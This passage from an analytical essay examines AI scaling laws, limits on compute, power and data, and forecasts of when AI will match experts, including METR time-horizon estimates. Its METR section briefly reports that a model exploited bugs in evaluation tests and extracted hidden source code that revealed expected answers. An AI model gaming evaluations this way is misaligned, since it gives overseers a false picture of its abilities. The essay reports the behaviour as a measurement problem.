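where Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and K and c are constants for each benchmark. If a hundredfold increase in compute halved −log Q, a model that scored 50 percent would rise to 71 percent, then to 84 percent after another hundredfold increase.

They fitted this law to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5 to 6 at worst, on school mathematics problems. This is strong evidence that some test scores follow regular trends. But at the industry's rate of growth, 6.7 times the compute is only a little more than a year of progress. The researchers also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy, so the method can't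 predict when models will start to succeed at a task that none can yet do. The tasks that separate current AI from top experts are often of this kind.

The law's developers assumed its upper limit of 100 percent. Even if they were right, a model with a perfect score in school mathematics could still be far less capable than the best mathematicians.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability are artefacts of how researchers score models. They argued that all-or-nothing measures make smooth progress look abrupt, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts.

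Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a grader accepts it only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right half the time gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement in accuracy per token therefore raises the model's score from almost zero to 60 percent.

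This explains some of the jumps, but other researchers have found jumps that remain under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large exams with three measures, two of which gave partial credit according to the probability the model assigned to each answer. On all three, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that the sceptics' test for emergence is too strict. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fail it, although most people would call the last step a jump.

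Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. Developers start training from random parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that otherwise identical models split into clusters depending on those starting values. Some learned a task and others failed, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned this task earlier on average, and the ability appeared abruptly in each model that learned it.

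The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into a version of the model from just before it, the earlier version could do most of what the later one could. The models were small and the tasks very simple, so the result may not extend to tasks like legal reasoning. But the experiment shows how average loss can fall smoothly even when a model makes many separate, abrupt gains.

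When abilities appear suddenly with scale, failure at today's scale is weak evidence of failure at the next, but nobody can be confident about which scale will be enough. The debate over measurement matters less to the scaling argument than it may seem. A customer who needs a working program cares whether all of it works, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right one even if it makes progress look abrupt.

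### Poor returns for the money

Ord accepts that loss falls predictably but objects that it falls far too slowly for the compute required. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving it again would take another factor of a million. He notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, he writes, people would see the need for such large increases for each visible improvement as a sign that an approach was failing. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given loss, but in his view the compute needed still rises no less steeply as loss falls.

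The figure of a million depends on counting the part of the loss that no model can remove. Under the 2022 formula, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, so a model like Chinchilla could never halve its total loss of 1.94. It could, however, halve its reducible error, the part above 1.69, with 100 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance from the lowest possible loss might be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in it could mean a significant gain in quality. Ord's use of total loss therefore makes the returns look worse than they need to. But a hundredfold increase in compute is still very expensive, and neither measure shows how much more useful the model will be to a buyer.

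Ord makes the same point about usefulness. He thinks the financial returns might grow much faster than the technical ones, and that paying thousands of times more could be a good deal if the result could do half of all human work. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader cited OpenAI's claim that its revenue and compute had both roughly tripled each year. Ord rightly replied that the growing revenue may be what paid for the compute, in which case the figures don't show that more compute produces more revenue.

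Another reply, from the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that a slightly better technical score might be much more valuable if it crosses a threshold. For example, a $100,000 query might be worth its price if it could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The author wasn't sure whether such thresholds exist. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 make them more plausible, since a nearly correct proof of an open conjecture is worth far less than a correct one. They are less plausible for routine work like answering customers, where a slightly better answer is usually worth only slightly more.

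Ord's objection mainly casts doubt on the premise that compute will keep growing, because companies could run out of money before their models reached expert level. It doesn't undermine the link between scale and error.

### Reinforcement learning since 2024

Since 2024, companies have scaled more than pretraining. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts showed that o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose with the compute used for this training and with the compute used to answer each question. Progress then sped up, with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rising by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

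Reinforcement learning changes the scaling argument because it trains a model directly to succeed at tasks. Developers no longer have to hope that better prediction of text will bring a particular ability, provided that they can grade attempts automatically. Researchers can also fit laws to the success rate itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

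R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

R is the success rate after compute C has been used on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the rate at the start, and M is the ceiling that the method approaches. H is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. In these experiments, curves fitted to early training closely matched the final results. Different training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot.

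*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training results almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

Twice the compute is too little to tell the two laws apart. Suppose that a model starts at 20 percent, that its ceiling is 80 percent and that k is 1. The table compares its S-curve with the straight line that touches the curve at its midpoint:

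| Compute, as a multiple of H | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 79% | 119% |

The straight line must stop holding eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. But the first three rows alone don't show whether the model would stop at 80 percent or continue to 95. If top experts score 90 percent on the same problems, the model would fall short of them in the first case and overtake them in the second. A better training method might raise a low ceiling, but the scaling law can't predict when anyone will find one.

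Laws for reinforcement learning may also be harder to generalise than those for pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns from fixed text, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted several such laws, but concluded that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. A company that has found a reliable trend for programming exercises therefore can't assume a similar one for running a business.

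Ord argues that reinforcement learning is also very inefficient, because an hour of it can teach a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining. A model in pretraining gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. But the kind of information matters too, since learning that a method of proof works may help a model more than learning the next word of a thousand advertisements. Early reasoning models also needed little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. That left a lot of room to increase reinforcement learning cheaply, but the room is shrinking. In February 2026, Ord estimated that companies could increase it about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining.

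Ord raises a more serious problem for the claim that AI will reach expert level at nearly everything. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and companies mostly use it on tasks they care about. Benchmarks tend to contain the same sort of task, so Ord thinks their scores are a worse guide to a model's other abilities than they were before 2024. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training very well, but judging a novel or choosing a business strategy does not. Progress in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence of progress in those other tasks, unless the skills carry over.

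### Paying for more thought

A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to this extra spending. If he is right, a model could match experts on a test and still be too expensive to replace them.

Krajewski and colleagues studied a simple form of extra computation, in which a model attempts a programming problem several times and passes if any attempt works. More attempts raised the pass rate along a regular curve, and they helped more for models trained with more compute. Training compute and repeated attempts therefore complement each other, at least where somebody can recognise the successful attempt.

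Ord is neutral about whether the scaling laws for pretraining will continue to hold, but he expects companies to run short of affordable ways to exploit them. He guesses that scaling will become roughly half as important to progress as it has been since 2020, unless someone finds a new kind of scaling to take over. In early 2026 he expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. Epoch AI's index was still rising at its faster rate in November 2026, which fits his forecast for that year only if the slowdown was too small to notice. His forecast of a larger slowdown from 2027 was still untested.

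## How far compute and data can keep growing

The scaling argument depends on compute and data continuing to grow until models reach expert level. Both require things that are hard to increase quickly, such as chip factories, power supplies and text that models haven't already been trained on.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI publishes most of the figures below and updated them in November 2026. The figure for total capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

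| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

Training compute grows faster than spending because chips improve. If a company spends 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, it gets 5.2 times the compute.

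Training compute also grows faster than the world's supply of chips, so each leading run needs a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a leading run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If compute per run keeps growing fivefold a year and total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, with runs getting no longer, one run would need every AI chip in the world after about nine years. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, that would happen after about five years.

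The fivefold rate is a trend across many models, but the largest known training run has grown more slowly recently. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, put it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 47 times the estimate for GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier, so the record has grown only about threefold a year. This may understate growth, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. GPT-4 was also unusually large for its time.

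### Four limits on a training run

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if a company was willing to pay for it. It considered four limits:

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
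| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which in turn took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model whose training needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together were then using about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could probably gather 8 gigawatts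 by spreading a run over several sites, and expected power to become the tightest limit.

The next limit was the supply of chips. Epoch AI's central estimate was that companies could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to one run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity. At the same ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 22 million H100s. The main obstacles to making more chips were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory.

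Delays within the training process also limit how large a training run can get. In each training step, a batch of text has to pass through all of the model's layers and back before the next step can start. Adding chips allows larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch teaches the model little more per step. The developer then needs more steps, and extra chips can't make each step shorter than the time signals take to pass through the system. This limit is well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a shortage of power or chips would probably stop a company first.

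### Progress towards the 2030 estimate

GPT-6 Astra used about one 213th of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. When a run reaches that size depends heavily on the growth rate from September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra:

| Growth of the largest run per year | What would produce this rate | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | The trend since 2020 continues | Early 2030 |
| 3 times | The record grows as it has since GPT-4 | Mid-2031 |
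| 2.5 times | Runs grow only as fast as chip sales | Mid-2032 |
| 1.49 times | Spending stays flat and only chips improve | Early 2040 |

Construction is still keeping up with the faster rates. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, about a fifteenth of what the 2030 run would need. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would be large enough for the run by early 2029. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and if no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

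*AI in 2030* found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It projected that the largest models would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. According to the paper, companies could justify the expense if their revenue kept tripling every year. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that for a while, rising from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

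The report was too cautious about what the compute would achieve. It said that scaling had so far brought little improvement on tasks such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help, but AI was solving famous open problems within about a year.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Leading AI companies have so far increased their compute faster than the chip industry has increased its output, by taking a larger share of that output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's supply tripled in 2025. OpenAI still had only 10 to 15 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and the five companies with the most compute for frontier AI probably had less than half between them. But if two companies with a combined 20 percent keep quadrupling their compute each year while the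 world's supply triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

To maintain fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then only doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7 percent of the world economy at its present size. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

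Some companies are already reaching the limits of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for a time, but lenders will want evidence that the data centres earn money. AI companies had not cut back by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

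Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimated the typical wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment | What the company needs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
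| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Investors may want to see what one generation of data centres earns before paying for a much larger one, and any delay carries over to later generations. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

This argument is weaker if investors don't wait, and lately they have often committed money to new sites before older ones have proved profitable. Companies have also built some sites unusually fast. The first Colossus took 122 days, and Epoch AI now expects Hyperion at least a year earlier than its original estimate of 2029 or 2030. But it is much harder to speed up the construction of a chip factory than of a data centre.

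AI chips and memory were already in short supply in 2026. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent by May. The chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity during the year, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

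Power is short in particular places. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, the largest hub, could double to about 10 gigawatts by 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency found in November 2026 that planned projects there and in Texas far exceed what the local grids can now support. Companies can avoid some of the delay by building their own power plants. Epoch AI had estimated that powering the chips would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, if it can get the equipment.

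AI companies also have to divide their chips between training models and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Its demand estimates are very rough because they rely on signs like the number of tokens Google processes. If they are even approximately right, each chip a company uses for training costs it a growing amount in lost sales.

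### What happens when spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a sharp slowdown. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. The newer system is about 160 times as powerful, which means growth of 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth comes from higher spending, because the compute a dollar buys increases only about 1.4-fold a year.

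If the cost of the largest system kept rising at its recent rate of 2.35-fold a year, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought companies might just be able to afford $140 billion, but not $770 billion unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Without that success, spending would level off and compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. The largest systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

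A reader objected that Nesov's estimate of 1.4-fold yearly growth in compute was too low. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and each chip improved 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of about 22. Chip sellers could also cut their large profit margins when demand weakened. Nesov replied that lower margins would be a one-off gain, worth less than three years of progress even if they removed 60 percent of a system's cost. Another reader expected that if compute growth slowed by 2029, AI progress would slow noticeably only in 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of their hardware.

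Spending can't keep doubling forever, and none of these replies changes that. They mainly bear on how sharp the slowdown would be. When it happens depends more on revenue, and spending in 2026 makes a $140 billion system in 2028 look less extraordinary than it did when Nesov wrote.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that this amount would grow 50% by 2030. Much of this text is poor training material. Images, audio and video could perhaps triple the supply of data.

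The amount of text a model needs grows more slowly than its compute. If developers enlarge the model and the data at the same rate, as the scaling laws for pretraining recommend, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. With 20 tokens per parameter and training compute C, the requirement is

D = √(20 × C / 6)

which comes to about 820 trillion tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest datasets that Nesov could find in companies' published figures in 2025 had about 40 trillion.

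Many current models need more training data than this formula suggests. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to train to a given level of performance. But Nesov cites a January 2025 experiment in which the best use of compute required about six times as many tokens per active parameter when only one parameter in 32 was active. Nesov multiplies this by a higher starting ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta measured for its Llama models, to get 240. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 2,800 trillion tokens, several times the text on the indexed web.

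Developers can train on the same text more than once. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov describes, training on a dataset about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. So 164 trillion good tokens might be enough to meet the 820 trillion requirement, but the larger requirement would take about 190 trillion, used 15 times. Repeating text can even work better than adding more. When the experimenters kept only the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia and used it twice, the model did better than with the whole dataset used once.

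That experiment used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. One of Nesov's readers suspected that a huge dataset already repeats the same facts in different words, so a model would learn less from further passes over it. Another reader replied that more text still helps with rare subjects. If a topic comes up only once in every hundred billion tokens, a dataset needs trillions of tokens to include it even a few dozen times.

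### Data that models produce

Synthetic data is training material that AI systems write. Epoch AI expects it to make up for a shortage of human text before 2030, partly because reasoning models already produce a lot of it. These models train on their own graded attempts during reinforcement learning, so developers are using compute to make data, and their need for human text grows much more slowly than their compute.

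A small amount of such data can have a large effect. Nesov describes an experiment called s1, in which 1,000 worked solutions were enough to bring ordinary language models close to models trained with reinforcement learning. This could help a company with little data, but it also suggests that the models already had most of the necessary ability and that the examples mainly taught them to use it.

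Another experiment supports this worry. Researchers varied how many attempts models got at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

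If this held generally, data from a model's own attempts could never take it far beyond what it had learned from human text. But the models in this experiment were trained for only 150 to 450 steps. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, improved far beyond its starting point through reinforcement learning, without learning from any human games. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 also make a low ceiling in mathematics implausible, though it's hard to tell from outside how much of that success came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining.

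Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to grade the results. Programming exercises are easy to generate and grade, but an environment for training a model to run a company would have to simulate customers, rivals and employees over several years. The model might also learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Good environments could therefore become scarcer than text, especially for expert work whose results take a long time to appear.

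### Getting more from the same hardware

Even if hardware grows more slowly, better algorithms can achieve the same result with fewer operations. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase would take if training compute grew at its current rate, and if it grew only as fast as chips improve:

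| Growth in training compute per year | Hundredfold increase in training compute | Hundredfold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.49 times | 11.5 years | 3.1 years |

So a fourfold delay in hardware would delay effective compute less than twofold, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test new ideas, and slower hardware growth would limit them to fewer or smaller experiments. AI that does research could make up for this by choosing better experiments.

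The figure of threefold a year comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which examined the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. That price fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This rate is for running models, and the rate for training them could be different.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, more recently estimated a faster fall in price. They found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

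How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the subject and on how long ago AI first reached that score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better efficiency.

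Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline using the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. Someone who always switches to the cheapest model that can do an old task may save nearly as much as Roodman and Bye calculate, while someone who keeps buying newer models that reason for longer may save nothing.

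Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated price decline by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the total.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in training have a similar problem. The LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. If the first model to reach a given level of capability used an unusually large amount of compute, as some of xAI's Grok models did, the estimate overstates the later savings. At levels unaffected by those models, the post still finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The data also omit many proprietary models because only their developers know how much compute they used.

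Even a perfect measure of these savings would show only how fast other models catch up with the best ones. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so a cheap model may match last year's best model partly because a company had already paid to train the better one. The falling cost of matching an old score therefore doesn't show that companies could reach new scores without more compute.

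Some algorithms also work only at scale. *AI in 2030* points out that reinforcement learning for reasoning succeeded after pretrained models had become large enough to benefit from it. Crediting the whole gain to either the new method or scale would understate the importance of the other. It is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed, because compute and algorithms have improved together since 2020.

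## How trends are turned into dates

To turn growth in compute and better algorithms into a date when AI will replace researchers or match top experts, a forecaster has to choose something to measure, estimate how fast it is changing, and decide what value corresponds to the milestone. Some forecasters compare training compute with the human brain. Others track the length of the tasks AI can complete, or simulate an AI company whose models speed up its own research. The choice of value is usually the weakest part of the forecast, because nobody has yet observed an AI that has reached the milestone.

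### Compute compared with the brain

Early forecasters assumed that a machine could match a person once it did about as many operations per second as a brain. The AI Futures Project recounts that Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asked how much compute it would take to train such a machine, not just to run it. The method has four steps:

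1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that does comparable work, using the algorithms of 2020.
3. Project the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year.
4. Find the year in which the projection reaches the requirement.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Cotra treated this as one of several possible requirements, since nobody knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child. At the other extreme, she estimated that all animals' nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. After weighing the possibilities, she arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

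The lifetime figure has turned out to be far too low for current methods. GPT-6 Astra's training took more than 900 times as much compute, and Astra still doesn't match top experts at everything.

Compute and algorithms improved faster than forecasters had expected, so any given requirement would be met sooner. Suppose training needs ten billion times the effective compute of the largest run in 2020. Reaching that level would take 33 years if effective compute doubled every year, but eight and a half years if training compute grew fivefold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, since effective compute would then grow 15-fold annually.

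Faster growth also makes uncertainty about the requirement matter less. Cotra's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take 56 years to cover at the slower growth rate but only 14 at the faster one, if companies could keep that up.

Tom Davidson later built a model that added the effect of AI on AI research. Its original date for AGI was 2040, but updated figures for compute and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good. That seems generous, since the method has given dates as far apart as 2010 and 2050.

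### How METR measures a time horizon

Newer forecasts start from what AI can already do. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR records or estimates how long people take on a set of software and research tasks, has an AI agent attempt them, and fits a curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

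Here p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and 20 percent of tasks that take 20 hours. An agent with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with a five-hour task, since it fails at half of them. The five hours refer to the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

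The table gives some of these 50 percent horizons. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update.

| Model | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
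| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not given |

The intervals widen because few tasks are hard enough to challenge the best models. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the time for the rest.

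The estimated growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. Revising the tasks made the trend steeper because it raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and cut those of two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update.

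Cheating has made some models hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

### From five hours to a working year

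Suppose that AI can replace a company's programmers once its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. Starting from five hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon has to grow 400-fold. That is log₂(400), or about 8.6 doublings. If the target is three working years, or 6,000 hours, it takes 10.2 doublings. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the dates are:

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
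|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 31 months (mid-2028) | 37 months (late 2028) |
| 4.5 months | 39 months (early 2029) | 46 months (autumn 2029) |
| 7 months | 60 months (late 2030) | 72 months (late 2031) |

Tripling the target delays the date by six to twelve months, while using the slowest growth rate instead of the fastest delays it by more than two years. Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. With the curve above and b equal to 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a forecaster who wants 80 percent reliability has to add two doublings, or nine months at 4.5 months each.

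New measurements also change the starting point. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. A horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, is 5.6 doublings short of 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, counting from Astra's release in September 2026 gives a date of October 2028, a few months earlier than the calculation from Opus 4.5.

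All these figures assume a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project argues that the doubling time should eventually shrink, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would reach one working year after about 27 months and become infinite after 45. Shortages of chips or money could instead lengthen the doubling time. People disagree a great deal about the trend's shape, and past data fit several possibilities.

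### Simulating automated research

The AI Futures Model tries to account for these changes in growth by simulating an AI company. The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** AI takes over more of the company's programming, which speeds up its research, until the company has an Automated Coder (AC), able to replace all its programmers.
2. **Automating research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), able to replace its researchers too.
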